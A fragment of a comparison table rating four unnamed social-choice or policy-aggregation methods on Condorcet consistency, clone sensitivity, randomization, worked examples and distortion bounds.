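| Exists for every finite list | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May require randomizing | No | No | No | Yes |
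| Picks the Condorcet winner if there is one | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Needs weights on opponents | No | Only for continuous families | Yes | No |
| Effect of exact copies | A copy of the winner ties with it | Can change the winner | Can change the winner unless copies share one weight | Copies share one policy's weight |
| Five-rater example | None | A, B and C tie | A | 0.2 A, 0.2 B, 0.6 C |
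| Five-policy matrix | None | Policy 4 | Policy 4 | Equal mix of 1, 2 and 3 |
| Upper bound on distortion | 2.53, if there is a winner | 5.07 | 5.07 | 2.53 |
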